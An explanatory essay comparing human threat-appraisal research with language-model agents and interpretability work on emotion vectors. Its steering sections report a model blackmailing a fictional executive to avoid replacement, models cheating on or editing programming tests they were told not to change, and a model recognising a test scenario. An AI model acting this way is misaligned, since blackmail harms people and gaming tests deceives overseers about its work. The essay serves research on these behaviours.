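# Where human threat appraisal fails as a model of language-model agents

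## Human threat appraisal, language-model context, and why they are compared

Appraisal theory is a family of theories holding that people react to what an event means to them, so the same event can frighten one person and leave another unmoved. Psychologists use it to explain stress, fear and much everyday hostility. For example, a child who takes a bump in the corridor for an attack is more likely to hit back than one who takes it for an accident. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, so that it can work through a task over many steps. Agents also encounter ambiguous events, such as a missing file or another agent overwriting some work, and what they do next depends partly on how they explain the event. Because of this resemblance, people may be inclined to explain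 agents with the human theory, but how well that works depends on which part of the theory they use.

### Appraisal in Lazarus's theory

The Berkeley psychologist Richard Lazarus recalled in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions* (1993) that in the 1950s he and his colleagues could not get stressful conditions to produce dependable effects. Under the same conditions, some people performed worse, some performed better, and some showed no change. Something in the person had to account for the difference, and he eventually settled on appraisal, the continual evaluation of what events mean for one's own well-being.

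*Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter* (Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues, 1986) divides appraisal into two parts. In primary appraisal, a person evaluates whether anything is at stake, such as their health, their self-respect, a goal at work, or the safety of someone they love. In secondary appraisal, they evaluate what they can do about it, which may mean changing the situation, accepting it, finding out more, or holding back from a rash act. When the stakes are high, the person sees a threat if they doubt they can cope and a challenge if they feel able to master the situation. For example, a large unexpected bill puts something at stake for everyone who receives it, but it threatens mainly those who cannot pay. Threat appraisal therefore involves both evaluations, but people who apply the term to machines tend to keep only the first.

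Folkman and her colleagues studied whether appraisals go with what people do. They interviewed husbands and wives from 75 married couples in California separately, five times each, about the most stressful encounter of the past week, which gave 750 encounters. How people coped varied with what they thought was at stake and what they thought they could do. An earlier study by Folkman and Lazarus had found that people worked on the problem itself more often when they judged it changeable, and on their feelings more often when they did not. This is decent evidence of association but weak evidence of cause, because the same interview supplied both the appraisal and the coping, and a person who remembers confronting a problem may also remember having thought it worthwhile to do so.

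The film experiments of the 1960s give better evidence about cause. Lazarus and his colleagues showed people distressing footage, in one case a workshop safety film in which a saw throws a board that kills a man, and recorded their heart rate and skin conductance throughout. The footage stayed the same, but some viewers first heard a short passage. One version denied the harm by saying the accidents were staged, another encouraged detachment by presenting the film as instruction in shop safety, and a third dwelt on the pain. Compared with viewers who heard no passage, those who heard the denial or detachment version had markedly lower stress, both self-reported and physiological, and those who heard the version about pain had more.

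Appraisals can also change after the fact, which Lazarus called reappraisal. In his example, someone angered by a spouse's demeaning remark comes to see it as the unintended result of illness or pressure at work, and no longer has a reason to be angry. Lazarus (1991) allowed for unconscious and preconscious appraisal, so people may not notice the first appraisal and need not revise it deliberately. The appraised event can also be internal. *From Who experiences stress to When It Occurs*, a recent restatement of the model, gives the example of a raised heart rate, which is itself stressful for some people but not for others.

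### A ruined drawing, step by step

Lazarus's theory covers stressful events of every kind. For slights by another person, researchers usually cite the social information-processing model, which Crick and Dodge (1994) set out in a review of research on children's social adjustment. Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro (2022) list its six steps in *A Dual-Mode Social-Information-Processing Model to Explain Individual Differences in Children's Aggressive Behavior*: encoding cues, interpreting them, setting a goal, generating possible responses, evaluating those responses, and enacting one.

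Suppose a girl comes back from the sink to find her drawing soaked and a classmate beside her desk, holding a jar of paint water. She first encodes cues, but she cannot encode them all, so she may notice the laughter at the next table and miss the dismay on the boy's face. Then she interprets those cues, concluding either that he tripped or that he did it on purpose. The second interpretation is a hostile attribution, which means taking someone's ambiguous act as intended to harm. Her interpretation influences her goal, which could be to rescue the drawing, to stay friends, or to get even. She then thinks of possible responses, such as shouting at him, telling the teacher, tearing up his picture or asking what happened.

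She now has to weigh them. In a formula by Fontaine and Dodge that Dodge (2024), in *Children's Defensive Mindset*, reproduces, each outcome *i* of a possible response gets a score

OS*ᵢ* = Oe*ᵢ* × Ov*ᵢ*,

where Oe is how strongly the child expects the outcome and Ov is how much she values it. The scores add up to an overall acceptability, and the first response to clear a minimum threshold can go ahead. If she is sure that tearing up his picture will make him sorry, wants that badly, and does not much care about the teacher, the picture gets torn. Dodge offers the formula as a heuristic and doubts that children compute anything of the sort. Its use is in showing why a hostile attribution is not enough for aggression. Depressed children, he reports, also attribute hostile intent at a high rate, but they judge retaliation to be a bad idea that they could not carry off, and they withdraw.

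Finally she acts, the boy reacts, and his reaction gives her a new set of cues. At every step she draws on her social knowledge, which is termed a "database" in the model. Dodge describes it as a stock of interpreted templates and scripts rather than a recording of past events.

The best-known test of the interpretation step comes from Dodge's doctoral work and resembles the ruined-drawing example. Boys aged 7 to 12 worked on a puzzle for a prize. During a break, each boy heard over an intercom what he took to be a rival looking at his puzzle, followed by a crash. The rival either announced that he was going to mess it up, tried to help but dropped it, or gave no motive. In all three versions the boy's puzzle was ruined, and he then had a few minutes alone with the rival's puzzle.

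| What the boy heard | Chronically aggressive boys who retaliated | Nonaggressive boys who retaliated |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | 47% | 40% |
| No stated intent | 20% | 7% |
| Helpful intent | 0% | 0% |

The damage was the same in every condition, so the differences between conditions came from the rival's stated intent. Dodge concludes that when the intent was ambiguous, the aggressive boys behaved as if the rival had been hostile. The figures support the milder claim that they leaned that way more than the other boys did, since 20% in the ambiguous condition is well short of 47% in the hostile one.

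Psychologists disagree about whether children go through all six steps. Dodge's later version gives emotion its own step, which includes changes in hormones and heart rate and the formation of goals. Verhoef and colleagues propose an automatic mode, in which a quick first appraisal triggers an action tendency (if frustrated, fight) and the child skips reading intent, setting goals and weighing responses. In their account, children reflect when bodily arousal is moderate and react automatically when it is very low or very high. They cite a study by Rabiner and colleagues in which aggressive, rejected children proposed more escalating solutions than their peers when told to give the first answer that came to mind, but not when told to wait 20 seconds and consider alternatives.

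### How an agent arrives at its next action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary,

*p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ),

and a sampling routine draws one. That token joins the end of the sequence and the computation runs again. Everything to the right of the bar is the context: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents, and all the text that the model itself has produced so far. With the network's weights fixed, as they normally are once a model is in use, the context settles the probabilities. Two runs with identical contexts face the same odds for the next word, apart from rounding in the hardware.

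Attention is the operation that brings earlier text to bear. At each layer the network holds a vector of numbers for every position in the sequence. To update position *t*, it computes a "query" vector there and compares it with a "key" vector at each position *i* up to and including *t*. It then turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one,

α*ₜᵢ* = softmax*ᵢ*(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the vectors, and adds up a third set of vectors, the "values", in those proportions. In the standard design any position can draw on any earlier one directly. A line from the start of a long task can count for as much as the line just before, if its key matches the query. Many models complicate this, for example by restricting some layers to nearby text, but no step in the basic operation requires old text to lose its force.

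To make a language model into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that checks its output for commands. When the model produces a command, the program runs it and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A session is one continuous run over this growing context. A new session starts without the earlier text unless something reloads it.

A language-model agent can face an ambiguous event like the ruined drawing. While working on some software, it might find that a configuration file it wrote earlier is missing. The log shows that a second agent is active in the same folder, but not why the file is missing. The model might produce "The other agent probably removed it while tidying up" or "The other agent is deleting my work". Both are plausible continuations. The sampled sentence becomes part of the context, and every later token depends on it as well as on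 the log. An interpretation may also remain unwritten, encoded in the vectors at earlier positions, where later positions can still access it through attention.

### The comparison at its strongest

At this level of description, the two processes have a lot in common. In both, the response depends on how an event is interpreted, so changing the interpretation can change the response even when the event stays the same. Lazarus changed the interpretation with a spoken passage before a film. Changing a model's answer by putting a line of instruction above a document follows the same design. Dodge's three intercom messages could serve as inputs to an agent with very little rewriting.

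In both cases, an early interpretation also shapes later ones, in two ways. First, it affects how later information is processed. Once the girl has decided that the boy did it on purpose, she looks at his face differently, and an agent with "deleting my work" in its context produces its next sentence conditional on those words. Second, it can lead to actions that create new evidence. If the girl tears the boy's picture, he will probably turn on her, which will give her better evidence of hostility than she started with. Dodge calls such attributions a self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, an agent that locks the second agent out of the folder may soon find real error messages and complaints in its context. This second process requires neither feelings nor a body, and it is the part of the human theory that needs the least adjustment to apply to agents.

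There is a further reason to expect resemblance. Models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, much of which describes people taking offence, explaining why, and getting their own back. A network that predicts such text well has to pick up the regularities in it, including the tendency of retaliation to follow a deliberate injury. The trouble is that this cuts both ways. If an agent behaves like an offended person, it may be running through something that works like appraisal, or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story, and a single episode will seldom show which. (Historical kinship is no help here. Dodge traces his model to Herbert Simon's 1967 account of problem-solving as a series of mental steps, and notes that people have credited Simon's work as a basis for artificial intelligence, but today's text-predicting networks owe little to it.)

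### Knowing about appraisal and acting on one

Discussions of models and emotion often merge the question of whether a model can infer how people appraise events with the question of whether the model's own behavior follows a process like appraisal. Most direct comparisons with people concern the first question.

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 short accounts of emotional events from the people who had lived through them. Each person explained in their own words the event's relevance, its certainty, its fit with their goals, their control over it, and who was accountable. They also rated the event on 22 appraisal items and reported their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five strangers read the story and tried to guess all of these answers. Six models did the same task, with the original person's answers as the standard.

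On the appraisal ratings, the strangers had a typical error of 0.389 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.357 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.365 for GPT-5.2. PsyLLM, a small model trained further on counselling dialogues, had the lowest error, 0.349, and the remaining three models did worse than the strangers. For negative emotions, Claude matched the person's own labels with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.639, against 0.564 for people. People did better on positive emotions, scoring 0.615 against 0.556 for the best model. The models had the most difficulty with accountability, control and certainty. The first two matter here because hostile attribution is a judgment about accountability and secondary appraisal is largely a judgment about control.

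Sun and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on how the models reach their ratings. In the first, they took cases where the stranger and the original person had disagreed sharply on some dimension and swapped one person's written reasoning for the other's. The predicted ratings of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 moved in the right direction on most dimensions. Llama 3.1 and PsyLLM responded weakly, and the ratings of EmoLLaMA, a model tuned specifically for emotional text, hardly moved. A model can evidently name emotions fairly well without tracking the appraisals thought to produce them. In the second test, each model received its own written account of the person's appraisals before giving its ratings. The real person's account had improved the appraisal ratings of all six models, but the self-written account made them worse for most, and GPT-5.2's score on negative emotions dropped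 by 0.103. The generated accounts tended to use exaggerated emotional language, which Sun and colleagues think may have carried over into the later predictions. This is a small example of a model's early interpretation distorting its later ones, although the model was interpreting another person's experience rather than its own situation.

The 2026 revision of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), by a team at Pennsylvania State University, examines the structure of emotion concepts rather than the accuracy of guesses. The team wrote and checked 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Seventy-two people in the United States each rated 30 scenarios on 17 appraisal dimensions, such as pleasantness and effort, and eight models rated all 270. The instruction was to imagine having been in the situation and having felt the named emotion. The overall arrangement of the emotions was similar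 for people and models, but the models' ratings differed more between emotions and varied less within each one. A simple classifier trained to recover the emotion from the ratings scored 0.26 on human ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on model ratings. Models from different companies also agreed with one another more closely than random groups of people did.

Some of the blur in the human ratings must come from measurement, because each scenario had fewer than four usable ratings per dimension and the raters agreed only modestly. But the team checked for sampling noise and found that a person's individual way of appraising was consistent across separate halves of the scenarios they had rated (*r* = 0.66), which would not happen if the differences were pure noise. The result also doesn't depend on naming the emotion. With the label removed, the models inferred a different emotion from the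 intended one 47% of the time, yet their ratings were still more sharply divided than those of people who had seen the label. The models' ratings of anger are therefore closer to the textbook pattern than people's are, which is a reason to be wary of using models in place of human subjects in studies of provocation.

Neither study addresses the second question. The Penn State prompts are in the second person, but a model that rates an imagined insult on a scale from 1 to 11 has no task that the insult obstructs and nothing to do about it afterwards. Competence at the first question does not settle the second in either direction. A good novelist can describe jealousy without being jealous, and a child who cannot yet tell "sad" from "mad" can still hit back. On conduct, the Penn State paper cites two conflicting lines of work. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that emotion vectors, the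 directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts, causally affect behaviour such as flattering the user or gaming the measure of success. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that models represent emotions only to interpret situations, and that emotions do not shape their internal processing as they do in people. To decide between these views for threat appraisal, researchers have to change something in the agent's own situation and observe what it does.

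### What makes a difference structural

The differences between brains and computers that matter here are structural, meaning that they change what the human theory predicts. Most differences don't matter, and a difference in material alone would leave the predictions unchanged. To check whether a difference is structural, we can take a prediction that a particular change will shift behaviour in a particular way, identify the part of the human process that the prediction relies on, and ask whether the shift should still occur in a system that lacks that part or has something else in its place.

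Dodge's puzzle experiment relies on stated intent. The prediction that open malice provokes more retaliation than an accident does not depend on having an amygdala. If an agent, which has none, also retaliates more against open malice than against an accident, the theory has predicted its behavior correctly on that point.

The 20-second delay in Rabiner's study gave children time to consider alternatives, and it is hard for a child to wait without considering them at all. A language model can wait without any reconsideration. Twenty idle seconds add no tokens, so the context and the probabilities of the next word stay the same. Spending those seconds generating text about other explanations does change the context, and might change the action. Tests that always combine delay with reconsideration could miss this structural difference for a long time.

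The same test applies to each of the six parts of the human process that matter most for hostile reactions: bodily arousal, fading of the reaction over time, reinterpretation, memory, personal history, and sensitivity to wording.

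## Bodily arousal in people and emotion representations in models

When a person interprets an event as a threat, their body reacts within seconds. The adrenal glands release adrenaline, the heart beats faster and harder, and the palms sweat. Cortisol, a slower stress hormone, usually peaks twenty to thirty minutes after the stress begins. Psychologists call this activation arousal, and a language model has nothing like it. Whether this difference is structural depends on what arousal adds to hostile reactions beyond the effect of the interpretation that triggered it.

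A driver narrowly avoids a lorry on her way to work. Ten minutes later the danger is over, but her heart is still beating faster than usual and her muscles are ready for quick, forceful movement. Her attention may also have narrowed; J. A. Easterbrook argued in 1959 that aroused people use fewer cues. Arousal has changed both what she notices and what she is inclined to do. The feeling doesn't identify its cause, so if she now opens a curt message from a colleague, she may blame the colleague for agitation that the lorry caused.

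### Arousal and its mistaken causes

Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer tested whether people look around them for the cause of a racing heart. In *Cognitive, Social, and Physiological Determinants of Emotional State* (1962), they told male students that they were testing a vitamin supplement, but injected them with adrenaline or, in a comparison group, salt water. They told some of the men on adrenaline that their hands might shake and their hearts might pound. They told others to expect no side effects, or the wrong ones, such as numb feet. Each man then waited with a stooge, who either played with paper planes and a hula hoop or grew steadily angrier over an insulting questionnaire. Schachter and Singer expected only the men who couldn't explain their symptoms to take on the stooge's mood.

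The evidence for this is weaker than textbooks often suggest. The mood score was each man's happiness rating minus his anger rating. With the playful stooge, men who had no explanation for their symptoms averaged 1.78, only slightly above the 1.61 for men given salt water instead of adrenaline. Informed men averaged 0.98. With the angry stooge, every group described itself as more happy than angry, and the evidence of anger came from observers behind a one-way mirror. The contrast with salt water became clear only after Schachter and Singer excluded the men who had worked out that the injection was causing their symptoms.

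Two studies in 1979 failed to reproduce the result. Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo reran the playful condition with adrenaline and found that unexplained arousal did not make participants happier. Christina Maslach induced the arousal by hypnosis, and her participants reported negative feelings whichever mood the stooge displayed. Schachter and Singer disputed both procedures. In *The Schachter Theory of Emotion* (1983), a review of two decades of work, Rainer Reisenzein found no convincing evidence that emotion requires arousal, or that people will interpret unexplained arousal as whatever emotion the situation suggests. He did find support for a narrower claim, that arousal from an unrelated source strengthens an emotion when people mistake the source of the arousal.

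Dolf Zillmann had been studying that narrower effect under the name of excitation transfer. In a 1972 experiment with Aaron Katcher and Barry Milavsky, men received electric shocks from a partner, then either pedalled hard on an exercise bicycle or did something sedentary before getting a chance to shock the partner back. Pedalling made men give stronger shocks if the partner had provoked them, but had little effect on the others. Joanne Cantor, Zillmann and Jennings Bryant (1975) tested the effect of timing by showing men an erotic film straight after exercise, a few minutes later, or once their bodies had fully recovered. Only the men who watched after a few minutes rated the film as more arousing. Their hearts were still beating fast, but they no longer felt the effects of the exercise and so had stopped attributing their arousal to it.

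Arousal is also not a single quantity. Jim Blascovich and Joe Tomaka's challenge-and-threat model, developed in the 1990s, connects Lazarus's two appraisals to the circulation, using the relation

mean arterial pressure = cardiac output × total peripheral resistance,

where cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute and resistance depends on how tight the blood vessels are. The heart works harder in both states. When people expect to cope, their vessels widen, so resistance falls and output rises. When they doubt it, the vessels stay as they are or tighten, and output hardly changes. Two people with the same heart rate may therefore be in quite different states. Tomaka, Blascovich and colleagues (1997) also tested which comes first. Instructions to treat a mental arithmetic task as a challenge or as a threat produced the matching circulation, but producing the circulation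 directly, with exercise or cold, did not change how people appraised the task.

There is good evidence that appraisal changes the body and that leftover arousal amplifies the next reaction, but poor evidence that arousal creates an interpretation on its own.

### An overheard threat and a rigged game

The usual evidence for the role of arousal in hostile attribution is an experiment by Dodge and Somberg (1987), reported in *Hostile attributional biases among aggressive boys are exacerbated under conditions of threats*. They tested how 65 boys aged 8 to 10 interpreted other children's intentions in relaxed and threatening conditions. Halfway through, the experimenter left, supposedly to fetch another boy. Over an intercom, the participant then heard a recording of a boy saying that he didn't like the participant and would get into a fight with him. Before the threat, aggressive and nonaggressive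 boys attributed hostile intent about equally often. Afterwards, the aggressive boys did so more often than the nonaggressive boys.

The tape may have affected the boys' judgment because the threat upset them, which is the obvious explanation, or just because it reminded them that boys can be hostile. Orobio de Castro, Slot and colleagues (2003) raised the second possibility in *Negative Feelings Exacerbate Hostile Attributions of Intent in Highly Aggressive Boys*. In an earlier study by Graham and Hudley, nonaggressive participants who had just memorised sentences about deliberate provocations made markedly more hostile attributions. The selection of the boys was also a problem, because Dodge and Somberg's aggressive group consisted of boys whom their classmates also rejected, and rejected boys have more experience of real hostility to be reminded of.

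Orobio de Castro's team therefore looked for a way to upset boys without involving another person. They recruited 57 boys aged 9 to 13, of whom 29 were highly aggressive and in special education, 12 were moderately aggressive and 16 were not aggressive. Each boy listened to four stories in which another boy spoils something for unclear reasons, and explained why the other boy had done it. He then took a break and played a computer game for a prize. The program kept him alive until he had almost won, then stopped with an error message about the Escape key, which was too far from the game keys to hit by accident. He lost the prize and then judged four more stories. At the end, he played a version of the game he could only win, and got the prize.

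All three groups became angrier, by about three points on a ten-point scale. Hostile attribution rose significantly only in the highly aggressive group, by a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46). This supports the idea that a bad mood can make some children read more hostility into events, even when nothing has reminded them of hostility. It also fits a 2019 meta-analysis that found a stronger link between hostile attribution and aggression in emotionally engaging tests.

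This support is weak, though. The difference between groups only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049), and every boy heard the neutral stories first. The highly aggressive boys started with the lowest hostility scores of the three groups, which is unusual for such boys, and ended below the moderately aggressive ones, so part of their rise may be a return towards a more typical level. Their proposed responses did not become more aggressive, perhaps because many were already near the top of that scale. Because the boys rated their own feelings and nobody measured their heart rate, the result concerns negative mood more directly than arousal.

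The distinction between a reminder and a mood is useful here because a reminder, for a model, is text. An agent that has read "I'm going to wreck your work" in a log still has those words in its context when it finds a missing file, and they can make a hostile explanation more probable without anything resembling arousal. A version of Dodge and Somberg's experiment run on an agent could easily succeed for that reason alone. Researchers who want a test closer to the rigged game need to find something like a mood inside the model and change it without changing the text.

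### How Anthropic extracted emotion vectors

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a way of doing this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, 205,200 in total. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, speech, thoughts, circumstances and physical sensations.

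The team then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its residual stream, the vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. They averaged this activity over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for an emotion *e*, giving a mean *m*ₑ. The emotion vector is the difference between that mean and the mean across all the emotions:

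*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − (1/171) Σₖ *m*ₖ.

Subtracting the overall mean removes what all the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. Some features unrelated to emotion remained, so the team also recorded the model's activity on neutral dialogues. They found the main directions in which this activity varied, which together accounted for half the variance, and removed them from every vector. Most of the analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

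Researchers can use a vector obtained in this way to measure a model's activity or to steer it. The measurement shows how far the activity at a given token points in the "afraid" direction. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the team changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers, although the user's words were just as cheerful. The vector was evidently responding to what the dose meant rather than to frightened language.

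The direction along which the vectors differ most accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Positions along it correlate with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, at *r* = 0.81. The next direction accounts for 15% of the variance and correlates with human ratings of arousal at *r* = 0.66. Both correlations are based on the 45 emotions that also appear in an older set of human ratings. The arousal correlation means only that concepts such as "enthusiastic" and "outraged" lie towards one end and "nostalgic" and "fulfilled" towards the other. This ordering does not by itself show that anything in the model is agitated. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the arrangement particularly surprising, and expected that even a simple numerical encoding of the emotion words might show something similar.

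### Steering towards desperation

Researchers can influence a model's behavior by adding a multiple of a vector to its activity while it works, which is called steering. In the best-known test, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Steering strength is measured as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activity, and in this scenario a strength of 0.05 was enough to change the outcome completely.

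| Steering | Runs ending in blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Against "calm" | 66% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% |

These rates come from an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released version recognised the scenario as a test too readily to blackmail anyone, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The snapshot was also run without steering, fifty times on each of six variants of the scenario. The variants that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings before the model had written anything.

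Desperation bears a considerable resemblance to human threat appraisal, since it combines high stakes with a lack of acceptable options, which is roughly what Lazarus meant by threat. But the results for other emotions do not suggest that the model has a general level of activation. Steering against "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then wrote with more confidence and fewer moral reservations. So in this scenario nervousness reduced blackmail while desperation increased it, although both are agitated, unpleasant states. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the results either. Steering towards anger raised the blackmail rate up to a point, beyond which the model gave up its leverage by exposing the affair to the whole company. Each concept seems to produce its own pattern of behavior, whereas in Zillmann's experiments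 arousal from riding a bicycle strengthened people's retaliation, even though cycling is unrelated to revenge.

Steering the model's emotion representations could also change its choices without visibly changing its tone. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when the team steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% when they steered strongly towards it. In the published example of a desperate run, the reasoning reads as calm and methodical right up to the cheat. Steering against "calm" also raised cheating, but it filled the text with capital letters and outbursts. A person's arousal, by contrast, tends to show in their voice and movements as well as their choices, since a single bodily state affects all of them.

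### A signal that follows the current token

The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current token and the text about to follow, whether that emotion belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. They do not behave like a mood that persists in the background. Sofroniew and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a user's message that differ by one word. The user, who has been married for ten years, says that things have been really "good" or really "hard" lately and that the couple are throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow with close friends and live music, then asks what to do.

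At that word, the early layers show the largest difference between the versions. Over the description of the party, where the words are identical, the early layers hardly differ, but some of the difference remains in the later layers. The gap in the "happy" reading peaks at "throwing" and stays small through the rest of the description. It widens again at the last token before the model's reply, where "happy" is much higher in the "good" version, probably because the model is about to congratulate one couple and respond cautiously to the other.

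A hormone follows a different time course. Adrenaline in the blood falls after a shock and doesn't rise again just because the person is about to speak. In the model, the signal was low while it had little bearing on the text and returned when the reply depended on it, without any new bad news. A person in a struggling marriage may also brighten while describing the band and grow sombre when asked how things are, but their sadness presumably continues throughout.

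The team looked directly for such a continuous state, in case they had missed it. They generated dialogues that assigned a character an emotion at the start and then had the character express it, hide it, or talk or write about something else. They trained a classifier to recover the emotion from the model's activity during that character's turns. With fifteen possible emotions, chance is about 7%. The classifier was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion naturally, 76% when the character hid it, and 39% when the conversation was about a neutral topic.

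Despite those scores, the classifier failed on ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and its readings were very low overall, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The team treated the search as a negative result. They suggested that if a lasting state exists, the model may represent it in a form that such a classifier can't detect, or may hold it implicitly in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when needed. In the second case, the emotion would be more like a stored record than a hormone level in the blood.

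A later experiment supports the idea that emotional information can survive in this way. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They ran the text through the model again, adding a pleasant or unpleasant vector only while it processed the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would rather continue in. The text was identical in all conditions, so only the stored keys and values differed. The model's choices shifted towards zones with pleasant steering and away from those with unpleasant steering, in proportion to the steering strength. The effect was robust in five of the seven open models tested, and random directions had much smaller effects.

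This experiment is the nearest thing in models to upsetting a boy with a rigged game. A reminder cannot explain the influence, because the words stay the same. The effect resembles misattribution, in that the researchers cause the state and the model chooses as if it were a fact about the zone. But it differs from excitation transfer, because leftover adrenaline would affect both zones equally. Here the steering changed the model's preference between the zones, so at least part of the effect must have stayed tied to the passages where the steering occurred. A general mood could also exist, but the experiment would not detect it, since it would affect both zones equally. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit instead of the model's own, which suggests that the model stores something like "that place is bad" rather than "I had a bad time there".

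### What other models show

Anthropic's researchers studied their own company's model and released neither code nor stories, so it matters whether other teams get the same results in models that anyone can inspect. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, closely followed the published method, using 205,200 new stories and a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had not been trained as an assistant. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller assistant models and 1,539 stories written by each.

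| Model | Valence correlation with human ratings | Arousal correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base version | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.21 to 0.41 |

The ranges give each model's peak correlation with each of the two sets of stories, and the teams did not all use the same human ratings, so small differences mean little. Valence holds up well, but arousal is less reliable, and less so than the second row suggests. Hollowell found it as a separate dimension only with the full list of 171 emotions and only in later layers. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43, and he does not count arousal as replicated. In the two smaller models, arousal depended heavily on which model had written the stories.

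Neither replication included steering. The closest check on the causal claim is *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests and instructions not to edit them. Without steering, the model edited them in 97% of runs. Subtracting a "desperation" vector reduced that to 64%, while a random vector made no difference. On another task, adding the desperation vector raised the cheating rate from 41% to 83%. So the vector affects cheating in a second company's model too, though subtracting it left most of the cheating in place.

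Steering worked better with a "task badness" direction, which the team built from stories about everyday jobs going well or badly, with no cheating in them. Subtracting it cut the cheating rate from 97% to 39%. The team then split the direction into a part that overlaps with 53 emotion directions and a remainder that concerns the state of the task. At equal strength, subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder reduced it to 70%. Results in other models were weaker or mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating but adding it did not increase it, and in Gemma-4-31B steering worked on one task and had no effect on another. The interventions were strong in all of these experiments. The effective steering strengths in Qwen were about ten times the natural rise before a cheat, so such states probably explain only part of the cheating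 that happens without steering.

### Whether threat appraisal needs a body

William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body, and that without the pounding heart and shallow breath, only a cold judgment remains. On this view, a model has the vocabulary of threat appraisal but doesn't appraise threats. Some of the findings on emotion vectors fit this view well. The stories used to derive the vectors conveyed emotions partly through physical sensations, so the model represents the body through descriptions of it. Hollowell found that the passages that most strongly activated sixteen vectors from the fear family kept falling on the same few spots, and he compared the whole family to a single "racing-heart detector". *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes a parallel study in which steering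 along an arousal axis influenced whether models refused requests. The study's proposed explanation is that the vocabulary of refusal lies in a low-arousal, unpleasant region, so moving along the axis changes how likely the model is to use it.

On the opposing, functionalist view, a threat appraisal is defined by its causes and effects, so a representation with the same causes and effects counts as one, whatever it is made of. The steering results are the best argument for this view. Vocabulary in the ordinary sense cannot explain why a model cheats more under "desperate" steering while writing calmly, or why one avoids a zone because of a trace that appears nowhere in the text. Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool for removing steering from itself. It regularly removed unpleasant steering, more often at higher doses and significantly more often than it removed random directions.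 In animals, a large part of what distress does is make them act to end a bad state.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may be a proxy for the model's representation of its situation, such as running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so an emotion vector would pick them up without causing the behaviour. She points to Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and those for unpleasant emotions reduced them, while the desperation vector became more active before cheating. A difference in situation explains these results more easily than negative emotion causing misconduct in one case and preventing it in the other. She proposes checking whether emotion vectors are active when the model conceals a violation. If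 they are inactive while features for concealment are strongly active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

Her hypothesis counts against calling these states emotions, but much less against calling them appraisals. "An agent running out of options" is close to a paraphrase of Lazarus's secondary appraisal, and "this task is going badly" is an evaluation of an event against a goal. The emotional part of task badness reduced cheating more than the remainder did, which is some evidence that the directions represent more than the situation. However, directions built from stories about desperate people will inevitably represent desperate situations to some extent.

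The human evidence also counts against the claim that a threat appraisal needs a body. Lazarus treated bodily stress as a result of appraisal, and in Tomaka's experiments changing people's bodily state did not change their appraisals. A model can therefore have the evaluative part of the process without the arousal. The functionalist view is mistaken if it treats similar behaviour at one moment as proof that a state plays the same role, because that role also includes how the state persists, spreads and ends. Several predictions differ on those points.

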